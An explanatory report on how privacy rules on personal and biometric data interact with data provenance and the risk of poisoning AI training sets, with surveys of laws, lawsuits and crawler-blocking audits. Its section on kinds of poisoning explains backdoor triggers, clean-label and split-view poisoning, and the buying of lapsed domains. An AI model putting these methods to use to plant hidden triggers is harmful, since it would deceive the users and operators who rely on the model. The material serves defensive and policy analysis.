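# Privacy restrictions, data provenance and poisoning risk in AI training data

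## Provenance, poisoning and how privacy rules could connect them

AI models learn from training data such as photographs, voice recordings, web pages and medical records. Many of these records concern identifiable people, and privacy law limits who may collect, share and reuse them. Security researchers have shown that someone who gets a small number of altered records into a training set can change what the finished model does, which they call data poisoning. Limits on personal data could make poisoning easier, make it harder, or leave the risk roughly the same.

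Suppose a hospital wants a model to flag early lung cancer on chest scans, but its own archive is small. It would like to pool scans with fifty other hospitals, but its lawyers advise against it because the scans belong to identifiable patients. The hospital has five options left, each with drawbacks. It can train on fewer records and accept a weaker model. It can buy scans from a broker and take the broker's account of their origin largely on trust. It can download a public collection, which may well be a copy of a copy. It can train on synthetic data, which another model generated, and risk inheriting that model's flaws. Or it can join a federated learning scheme, in which each hospital keeps its scans and sends only model updates to a coordinator, so nobody at the centre sees the scans.

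A face-recognition company that isn't allowed to pool its customers' face scans has much the same options. Each option changes how much the developer knows about the data and who can tamper with it, but knowing more about the data doesn't always mean that fewer people can tamper with it. The hospital's own archive is probably the best documented of the five sources, yet a technician with ordinary access can still alter it.

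### Personal data, biometric data and provenance

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for instance by a name, a number, a location or a physical trait. If the hospital deletes a patient's name from a scan but a separate key still links the scan to the patient, the scan is still personal data because the patient can be identified indirectly. The legal term for this is pseudonymisation.

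Biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm unique identification. The GDPR's examples are facial images and fingerprints. The US Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) starts from the technology instead, and describes face recognition as one of several techniques that identify people by biological or behavioural characteristics, alongside fingerprints and iris scans. Statutes define biometric data differently, so a voice recording may be biometric data under one law and ordinary personal data under another.

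Provenance is the record of where data came from, on what terms, and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from four countries, recommends that organisations log the path data takes through an AI system. It also recommends keeping the log in a signed ledger to which people can add entries but not rewrite old ones. These measures are meant to help organisations trace malicious changes to their source and to stop any one party from altering the data unnoticed.

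A consent form provides part of a record's provenance by tying the record to a person, a date and a permitted use, which is why privacy compliance and security can overlap. Provenance establishes who supplied a record and when, but not whether its content is correct, so a dishonest employee can file a poisoned scan with all the right paperwork.

### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies poisoning as a training-stage attack, in which the attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples the model learns from. Other attacks target a finished model. NIST cites face-recognition experiments of both kinds. In one, researchers printed eyeglass frames that misled a system whose training had not been tampered with. In another, researchers poisoned the training of such systems so that objects like sunglasses and earrings worked as hidden signals to the model.

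Attackers also have different goals. Availability poisoning degrades a model for everyone. In 2008 researchers did this to a spam filter by training it on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to flag legitimate mail, which makes a filter useless if it happens often enough. This kind of damage is easy to notice because the developer's usual accuracy figures fall.

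Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on chosen cases without changing the rest. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, imagine a radiology model that misses early lung cancers mainly in certain demographic groups because an insider secretly added poisoned images to its training data. Average accuracy might barely change, and the errors would look like health disparities that doctors already know about, so nobody would suspect an attacker. NIST describes targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against", which seems fair given how little they affect the usual measurements.

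A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a single class. The model learned to associate the patch with that class and misclassified any image that carried the patch. The attacker doesn't have to decide beforehand which cases to corrupt, because any later input with the trigger produces the output they chose. A face-recognition gate, for example, could admit anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses. Ordinary testing is weak protection because the test images don't contain the trigger.

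Even a careful review of labels may miss poisoned examples, because some attacks leave the labels correct. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls some of the examples but not their labels, so a photograph filed under a person's name still shows that person. The aim can be general damage, an error on a chosen case or a backdoor. In one known technique, the attacker alters a picture too slightly for people to notice, but enough to bring the model's internal representation of it close to that of the case the attacker is targeting. Training on the picture then pushes the model toward giving that case the picture's label, which is wrong for it. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but the attacker they involve is more realistic, since labelling is often outside the attacker's control.

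Poisoning should also be distinguished from ordinary bad data. Mislabelled scans, duplicates and unrepresentative samples all damage models without any adversary. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large models tolerate a great deal of random noise, but that tiny amounts of deliberate noise are enough to produce specific mistakes. Roughly, this is because random errors mostly cancel out, while an attacker's records all push the model towards the same mistake.

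According to a 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, the investigation, the legal analysis and the repair all depend on whether someone acted on purpose. This distinction is especially important for arguments about privacy law. If the hospital trains on a small, skewed archive because it may not pool records, and the model performs badly on patients the archive underrepresents, the restriction may have done harm, but nobody has poisoned the data.

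Telling the two apart from the outside is hard. The NSA guidance's rule of thumb is that a gradual decline suggests drift, meaning that the world no longer matches the training data, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. That probably works for availability poisoning, but it would do little against the radiology attack above, which is designed to be hard to notice.

### An official concern without a reported case

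*Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2026), a short Congressional Research Service brief for the US Congress last updated on 16 April, covers systems that authenticate people by DNA, fingerprints, voice, gait or face. Their listed uses include airport screening, border entry and exit, criminal investigation and the identification of enemy combatants. Kelley Sayler, who wrote the brief, describes data poisoning as an adversary's attempt to secretly mis-train an opponent's AI, and writes that it "could present additional challenges for AI-trained biometric technologies". She adds that such failures might lead to violations of civil liberties or of the law of war.

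The brief says only that poisoning could happen, and reports no incident of anyone poisoning a biometric system. Its closing questions for Congress cover limits on biometric data collection and, separately, testing against people who fool a camera with makeup or prosthetics. Sayler does not suggest that limits on collection might raise or lower the risk of poisoning. The brief is good evidence that officials take the threat seriously, but it provides no evidence of how often poisoning happens or how privacy rules affect it.

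NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists a few documented examples. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mis-train Gmail's filter, and someone fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of a ransomware family until it misclassified that family. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders submitted, and none of the attacks was related to a shortage of personal data.

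### Four links

Anyone who argues that privacy law creates poisoning risk has to establish some or all of the following.

1. Supply: restrictions reduce the number of records that developers can lawfully use.
2. Substitution: developers who run short turn to sources they can trace less well.
3. Exposure: attackers can poison those sources more easily.
4. Detection: privacy rules make poison harder to find once it is in the data.

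The argument from supply, substitution and exposure fails if any one of those three claims is false. The detection claim doesn't depend on them, because privacy rules could make poisoned data harder to detect even in a hospital that always had enough data.

Different kinds of evidence apply to each. For supply, legal texts and lawsuits establish what developers may not do, but counting the records that disappear requires audits of datasets and economic comparisons of firms before and after a law.

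Substitution is harder to establish, because developers choose sources for price and convenience as well as for legal reasons. The natural evidence is case histories, particularly of face datasets that other people kept copying after the makers withdrew them. Case histories can show that substitution has happened, but they are much worse at showing how often.

The way some training data is distributed connects privacy to poisoning risk fairly directly. Carlini and colleagues observe that the makers of many large datasets publish a list of web addresses with labels, and every user downloads the content afresh. An attacker who gains control of a listed address can then swap the picture after the makers have looked at it, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. Privacy law does not explain the whole practice, because they cite copyright and the cost of storage alongside privacy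 as reasons for publishing lists. The five billion captioned images listed in LAION-5B, for example, take up several hundred terabytes.

Measuring exposure to poisoning requires two kinds of study, which people often confuse. Field studies test whether an outsider could get altered records into a real dataset, and how much that would cost. In controlled experiments, researchers assume the attacker has succeeded and measure how many poisoned records it takes to change the model. These experiments are also relevant to data scarcity, because a fixed number of poisoned records makes up a larger share of a smaller training set. The larger share helps the attacker only if success depends on the share of poisoned records rather than their number.

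The GDPR also affects detection, because its definition of "processing" covers consulting, combining and erasing personal data as well as collecting them. A hospital therefore needs a lawful basis to search patient records for signs of tampering. In federated learning, the obstacle is technical. A compromised participant can send the coordinator a malicious update, and the coordinator has no scans to check it against. This is called model poisoning because it acts on the model and not on the data. Researchers can study it through theory and simulation. For ordinary hospital databases, the main evidence so far is scenario analysis, which is weaker because it rests on expert judgement about events that have not occurred. Tests of verification tools, such as digital fingerprints of files, are relevant to both exposure and detection, because some checks can reveal a changed record without anyone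 having to read it.

No published study seems to follow the whole sequence from a legal restriction to a successful attack.

### Three readings

The most worrying interpretation is that privacy restrictions add security risk. Abtahi and colleagues describe a "privacy regulation paradox" in which the GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA protect patients but also create blind spots that attackers can use. An analyst has to compare patients with one another to notice that a group of them has been giving a hospital scripted medical histories, and hospitals tend to avoid such comparisons for fear of breaking the rules. The argument is coherent, but it rests on hypothetical attacks. Abtahi and colleagues also concede that both laws permit processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, so the obstacles are practical hurdles, not insurmountable legal barriers. Another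 part of their analysis implies that restrictions can also reduce risk, because an insider can insert poison at any institution that contributes to a shared dataset, and a rule that prevents pooling removes some of those entry points.

Privacy restrictions could instead reduce the risk. A developer who must show who consented to which uses of their data will find it hard to use photographs scraped from anonymous accounts. Much of the NSA's advice fits this view, including using authoritative sources, tracking provenance and controlling access. The guidance also lists privacy techniques among its security measures.

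At least one of these privacy measures, differential privacy, can also limit poisoning. It puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the result of a computation, including a record that an attacker wrote. The protection weakens as the attacker adds records, and NIST notes that differential privacy can reduce accuracy. Federated learning is also on the NSA list, but Abtahi and colleagues think it can amplify poisoning, so not everything that protects privacy also protects the model. Consent forms don't stop a radiology technician with authorized access from poisoning the data, and this kind of insider is the main threat in the hospital scenarios.

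Privacy rules may have little effect on poisoning risk. Developers of large models scrape the web because they need enormous quantities of text and images, and they would need them without any privacy law. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 500 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. An attacker who buys a lapsed web domain, or edits Wikipedia just before someone takes a scheduled copy of it, can succeed whether or not personal data are scarce. According to the NSA guidance, freshly crawled web data have no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to compare against.

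Even a hospital that uses only its own consented scans can be exposed to poisoning if it starts from a general model that someone else trained on web data, because the poisoning can persist in the model. Still, this reading is most convincing for general language and image models. A cancer detector also needs labelled scans, which the open web mostly doesn't have, and for those scans the privacy rules do affect which of the five options the hospital takes.

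## Legal texts and lawsuits: what may be collected and what must be documented

The main privacy laws in Europe and the United States set conditions on AI training with personal data but don't ban it outright. The conditions depend heavily on the kind of record. For example, a developer may be allowed to use a holiday photograph but still face a very large lawsuit for measuring the face in it. Some of these laws also require developers to document where their data came from. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are, mentions data poisoning by name.

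### Legal grounds under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, anyone who trains a model on personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is the most familiar, but asking millions of people is slow and many will never answer. "Legitimate interest" appeals to AI developers because it doesn't require anyone's permission. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* sets out the test. The developer must define a real and lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary to serve it, and show that the rights of the people concerned don't override it. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted that this ground can in principle support AI training, but only after a case-by-case assessment.

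The hospital with too few lung scans has a further problem, because it collected them to treat patients, not to train software. Under the rule of purpose limitation, an organisation can't reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lists what the organisation must weigh, including any link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data and how sensitive the data are. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards, so a university research project will usually have an easier time than a company that wants the same scans for a product.

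Scans are also health data, which the GDPR puts in a special category with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The GDPR prohibits processing such data by default, so the hospital needs an exception, such as explicit consent or a research law with suitable safeguards, in addition to its ordinary legal ground. Data minimisation then limits the hospital to the data it needs. That would stop it from sending home addresses with the scans, but it sets no fixed limit on the number of scans.

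People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, for instance after they withdraw consent or if the processing was unlawful. Researchers can refuse if erasure would seriously impair their work. This right can reduce the supply of training data, but it also gives developers a reason to keep good records, because they can't delete one patient's scans without knowing which they are and where the copies went.

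### The proposed change for AI training

The EU may soon loosen these conditions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would add a clause to the GDPR stating that AI development "may be pursued for legitimate interests". According to European Law Blog, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, kept the clause in February 2026, demoted it to an explanatory recital in May, and restored it in September as Article 88 bis. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. The clause isn't law yet. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported after the vote that the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position, and that the two institutions must then negotiate a final text with the Commission.

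Critics disagree about how much the clause would change. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls it "digital expropriation", and The Paypers reports noyb's argument that companies would enjoy a presumption that their interest overrides everyone else's. European Law Blog argues that the three-part test would survive, but lawmakers would settle in advance part of what developers now have to prove themselves. This reading seems closer to the clause's wording, though a regulator under pressure might well treat the clause as the presumption noyb fears.

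Accounts of the Council's text also conflict on whether it narrows the definition of personal data. The Paypers reports that it does, while Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) report that it keeps the existing definition. Much of the conflict probably comes from a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. Lewis Silkin says the article follows a ruling by the EU's highest court that the same data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone.

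An independent laboratory that received coded scans from the fifty hospitals might therefore be able to treat them as non-personal data, which would make pooling easier. But the laboratory would be unable to check a suspicious scan against the patient's file, and would have to ask the hospital that sent it.

### Photographs and face geometry

For images of people, the amount of restricted data depends mostly on whether a law covers the photograph or only the measurements that software takes from it. The Congressional Research Service divides face recognition into three steps: software detects a face in an image, extracts the face's features into a mathematical representation called a template, and compares that template with others. A photograph therefore has no template until software extracts one.

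The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, is the strictest American law on biometric data. It covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private company obtains any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their informed written consent. These duties also apply to buying the data, so a developer can't avoid them by going to a data broker. BIPA also forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from biometric identifiers, even with the person's consent.

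Under BIPA, a company that holds biometric data must publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its original purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the person, but it can leave an investigator with nothing to inspect if someone later suspects tampering. BIPA's security clause requires reasonable care to protect biometric data from disclosure, but contains no separate duty to protect it from alteration.

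Individuals can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, or for their actual damages if those are greater. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *From Timeclocks To AI Notetakers* (2026), a federal appeals court has confirmed that the limit applies retroactively. Even with this limit, a company that negligently collected face geometry from a million Illinois residents could owe $1 billion.

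BIPA does not count photographs as biometric identifiers. It also excludes X-rays, CT scans and information captured from patients in a health care setting, so it does not cover the lung scans at all. The related category of "biometric information" leaves out information derived from any of these excluded items, so defendants can argue that anything computed from a photograph is exempt. Plaintiffs reply that a scan of face geometry is itself an identifier, even if it was made from a photograph. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Illinois adopted the plaintiffs' reading and let a case over face templates made from photographs go ahead.

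If BIPA restricted photographs themselves, almost any image collection that includes Illinois residents would need a written release from each of them. If it restricts only templates built to recognise people, developers can collect the same pictures without releases, and most image datasets are unaffected. Between these, ordinary AI training may count as scanning face geometry, because a model that learns from faces has to represent them somehow. The photographs would then be formally exempt, but developers could do little with them without consent.

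European law makes a similar distinction. Under the GDPR's recitals, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. Other photographs are usually still personal data, so a European developer needs a legal ground to use them, whereas BIPA imposes no duties on the photographs it excludes.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. The ban has applied since February 2025. It rules out the cheapest source of face-recognition data, which is also one of the least traceable, since a scraper has little idea who uploaded a picture or whether anyone altered it. The wording doesn't seem to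 cover scraping the same pictures to train an image generator, because that doesn't create or expand a face-recognition database.

### The 2026 lawsuits against Meta and xAI

Two lawsuits filed in Illinois could decide how far BIPA's exclusion of photographs extends. In *Alvarez v. Meta*, the plaintiffs allege that Meta took photographs from Facebook and Instagram, extracted numerical representations of the faces, and used them to develop NameTag, an unreleased face-recognition system for its smart glasses. Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* describes a second, more ambitious claim that Meta's image generators Emu and Muse Image absorbed identity-related facial features from their training photographs, so that the models themselves contain biometric information. According to the complaint, Meta initially trained Emu on 1.1 billion image-text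 pairs.

If a court accepted that claim, BIPA would apply to general image models as well as face recognition, including models trained on images of people who never had a Meta account. Biometric Update notes that the claim is the plaintiffs' legal and technical argument, not an established finding. Before the suit, a Meta spokesperson said about NameTag that nothing had shipped to consumers and that the company was not building a central face database.

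In November 2026 Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case. Bott (2026) reports two arguments in *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Meta contends that BIPA's exemption for financial institutions and their affiliates covers it because it has a financial services subsidiary. This argument could end the case without a ruling on any question about photographs. Meta also argues that the plaintiffs can't show that it used their specific photos.

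The argument about specific photos shows how provenance affects the enforcement of privacy law. Outsiders generally can't inspect a company's training set, so the defendant's own employees are best placed to prove that a photograph was in it. Detailed records would let the developer check, but they might also help the plaintiffs, so a developer facing this kind of lawsuit may be better off with vague ones.

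The claim against xAI concerns pictures that users upload themselves. Scott Wilson, an Illinois resident, sued on 12 October 2026 over xAI's Grok chatbot, which can rate, edit and transform photographs of faces. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Not Just A Selfie* (2026), Wilson objects to the separate representation of his face that Grok allegedly derives from the photograph, not to xAI receiving the photograph itself. He also alleges, on information and belief, that xAI keeps biometric data in its training data.

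The Wilson complaint cites Grok's output as evidence that it measures faces. When users ask for a report on their looks, Grok gives details such as the angle of the jaw, which the complaint argues would require measuring the face. The complaint also points to edits that change someone's age or expression but leave the person recognisable. These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. A chatbot can produce a plausible jaw angle without measuring anything accurately, and keeping a face recognisable doesn't require the kind of template a face-recognition system would store.

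National Law Review describes several such suits against xAI in October, all at an early stage, and cautions that editing a photograph with AI doesn't automatically involve biometric data. Defendants in similar cases usually argue that their systems never identify anyone, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Courts have sometimes treated that as a question of fact, which makes it hard for defendants to win early and gives them a reason to settle. A developer might therefore avoid face data before any court has decided that BIPA covers it.

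### American health data

In the United States, HIPAA's privacy rule governs hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital that wants to share scans for research can ask each patient for a signed authorisation, or ask an ethics or privacy board to waive the need for one. It can also share a "limited data set", without names and other direct identifiers, if the recipient signs an agreement on how it will use the data.

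The remaining route is de-identification, after which HIPAA no longer restricts the data. An expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Alternatively, the hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. The list includes names, full-face photographs, voiceprints, medical record numbers, device serial numbers and every part of a date except the year.

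Someone investigating a suspicious scan would want several of those details, such as the machine that produced it and the day it was taken. HIPAA lets the hospital attach a code for finding the original record later, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the method of matching codes to records secret. The developer can then trace a scan only as far as the hospital, and not even that far if the scan came through a broker who dropped the code.

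### Duties to document and protect data

The GDPR restricts collection, but it also imposes several duties that should help against poisoning. Article 5, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, which is directly relevant to a scan that someone has altered. They must also keep the data appropriately secure, including against unauthorised processing and accidental damage. Under the article's accountability rule, they must be able to demonstrate that they comply.

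The GDPR's definition of a data breach covers unlawful alteration as well as theft. If an intruder poisons a hospital's patient scans, the hospital may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the change is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when a high risk is likely. Regulators would then hear about fewer incidents and might miss small cases of tampering whose effect on patients nobody can yet estimate.

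The ICO, the British regulator, advises AI developers on how to apply the general duties. It says technical teams should record every movement and storage of personal data, keep clear audit trails, and delete intermediate files as soon as they no longer need them. This advice improves provenance and privacy, but a developer who follows it carelessly may have a good log of changes and no old copy to check them against.

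The AI Act is more specific for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to have data management practices that cover labelling, cleaning, how data is collected, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act does not prescribe the technical means, and a developer could satisfy much of this by documenting whole datasets instead of individual records.

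Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The rule on pre-trained components would cover a hospital's developer who starts from a general model built by someone else. It's less clear how well the article fits the radiology technician, who is an authorised insider, although the sentence on data poisoning isn't limited to outsiders.

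Many systems fall outside these articles. A gate that only confirms that a traveller matches their own passport performs biometric verification, which the Act excludes from its high-risk category for remote biometric identification. A hidden trigger could still get the wrong person through the gate. The Act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research.

### What the 2026 Omnibus did to Articles 10 and 15

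A separate part of the Digital Omnibus has already become law and postponed both articles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moves their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, including many medical devices, it moves the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The requirement to address data poisoning remains, but as of late 2026 no developer has to meet it.

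If a company puts a cancer detector on the market before the relevant date, Articles 10 and 15 apply only if the company later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include those sold to public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Commission can also limit these requirements for medical devices and some other products where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

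The Omnibus widened one permission that could help detect poisoning. Developers of high-risk systems could already process special-category data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't suffice. Organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, may now do the same. A hospital checking for bias might discover an attack that makes a model miss cancers in one demographic group. But the hospital can't share the data with anyone else and must delete it once the bias is corrected, so outside investigators may have little data to examine.

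### Public summaries of training data

Article 53 of the AI Act places a different duty on developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty began in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the Commission's template, they must list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not every address. A reader could learn from the summary that a model was trained on a well-known image collection, but probably not that the collection included a picture from a lapsed domain that an attacker had bought.

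California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. It must also describe any cleaning or other processing and give the period of collection. This would help an outsider see whether a company had replaced restricted data with bought or synthetic data. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to check that the data is genuine, and it doesn't apply to non-generative models such as a cancer detector.

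### Orders to delete models

Poor records are a serious risk for developers because regulators can order them to delete a model as well as the data used to build it. The best-known case is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their photos and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. According to the complaint, Everalbum also combined faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to develop its recognition technology.

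The order required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, the face representations it had made without users' express consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC obtained a similar requirement against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models also lists erasing the model as a possible remedy when a developer has trained it on unlawfully processed data.

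A company can comply precisely with a deletion order only if it knows which records went into which model. If it has mixed its sources and lost track of them, it may have to delete models that never used the unlawful data, because it can't show that they didn't. Knowing which records went where would also help after a poisoning attack, when the company needs to identify the models trained on the altered batch. Developers who fear deletion orders therefore have a reason to keep documentation that also helps with security, although the Meta case suggests that fear of private lawsuits may discourage them from keeping it.

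Legal texts and court filings don't establish what developers actually do. A company might drop lawful data because its lawyers are cautious, or keep unlawful data because nobody has checked.

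## Audits and economic studies: how much data the restrictions remove

Since 2023, websites have closed a growing share of their pages to AI developers, but mostly for reasons other than privacy law. Economists who study the GDPR come closer to isolating its effect, though they measure how much data firms store, not what data anyone uses to train AI. Health research provides the most direct evidence on consent rules, which can exclude anywhere from almost none to most of a project's patients.

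### The 2024 audit of web domains

Many language models learn partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Dataset makers filter it into smaller collections such as C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, published *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues), an audit of the websites behind these three collections. It covered about 14,000 web domains, made up of the roughly 4,000 that contribute the most text and a random sample of 10,000.

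For each domain, the team retrieved monthly copies of the site's robots.txt file and terms of service from an internet archive, going back to 2016. Robots.txt specifies which parts of a site crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) may visit. A site can use it to allow Google's search crawler but block GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. The team sorted the terms of service automatically by whether they forbid crawling, AI use or both.

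Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as fully restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one AI developer or web archive from the whole site. In mid-2023, such domains accounted for about 1% of the text in the three collections. By April 2024, they accounted for about 5% of C4 and 28% of the text from C4's largest and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

These figures overstate what any one developer would lose. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. A developer that takes its web text from Common Crawl would therefore lose only about half of the 28%. The 45% is an even less reliable measure of lost data because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, most crawlers ignore terms of service. About 35% of the text from C4's largest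 sources came from sites whose terms forbade crawling but whose robots.txt did not.

A site that changes its robots.txt today also doesn't remove its pages from existing copies of C4, which comes from an April 2019 crawl. The audit therefore measures what a developer would miss by crawling the same sites again. Because a new crawl would collect less, developers have a reason to keep using old copies. The text in those copies is out of date, but an attacker who takes over a domain after the crawl can't change it.

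### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

They also sampled pages from popular sites in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text drawn from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the text that Common Crawl had gathered before 2024 came from pages that its crawler was barred from by August 2025. This is probably the closest thing to an update of the audit because it measures text rather than sites, but it covers a different collection. Longpre and colleagues had forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4% of all text by April 2025, but nobody seems to have rechecked the same domains to test this.

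Ordinary websites opt out much less often. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda took the site lists from Common Crawl, so they exclude sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. Using a random sample from the official Slovak registry, Lawenda found that the lists missed about a third of that country's opt-outs. Even in the registry sample, only 4.3% of reachable sites had opted out.

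There is less evidence on images, which matter more for face recognition. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a collection of image-caption pairs from the web. On the collection's 50 largest source domains, rules that named an AI crawler shut it out completely more than 80% of the time. But only 0.6% of the pairs sampled from a smaller version of the collection came from sites that shut out every crawler.

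### Why site owners block crawlers

The timing suggests that privacy law is not the main cause of the restrictions. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, but full restrictions rose steeply only in mid-2023, right after OpenAI and Google introduced named AI crawlers that site owners could block.

The kinds of sites that block AI crawlers also suggest a commercial motive. In the 2024 audit, 25% of the largest text sources had a paywall, compared with 2% of the random sample, and 53% carried advertising, compared with 5%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34% of news outlets blocked GPTBot but only 4% of shopping sites did. Several newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but blocked those of its competitors. A newspaper worried about the privacy of people in its articles would have little reason to make that exception.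 *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) also treats blocking as a business decision, in which a publisher protects its content but may lose visits from people who use AI tools.

In the EU, these opt-outs are based on copyright law. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use. A person described on a page cannot use this opt-out unless they also own the rights to the page.

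Site owners often haven't chosen the opt-out themselves. Lawenda traced 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones to default settings that e-commerce platforms and hosting companies had chosen for their customers. Between 60 and 95% of a provider's sites had the opt-out when it was on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. A company that runs many online shops can therefore change a country's opt-out rate by changing its default setting.

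Some of these blocks keep personal data out of training sets, whatever the owner's reasons. Forums and social media sites were among the main sources of new restrictions in the 2024 audit, and their pages consist largely of what people wrote about themselves and each other. None of the audits separates the personal data in the lost text from the rest, so they can't show how much of the loss is due to privacy rules.

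### Whether crawlers obey

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so a restriction removes data only if the crawler respects it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tracked visits by 130 self-identified bots to 36 of their institution's websites over 40 days. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, and the bots complied less as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file, and some apparent violations came from bots impersonating more compliant ones.

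The best-known training crawlers do better than this average. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller experiment in which seven AI bots visited a test site. Six respected robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh ignored it, and its operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude from this research that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl generally comply.

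According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. TollBit sells tools for charging AI companies for access, so it benefits if site owners think robots.txt is failing. PPC Land (2026) reports the company's more recent finding that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached addresses that sites had closed to them. But those agents aren't training crawlers, so the figure is weak evidence about training data.

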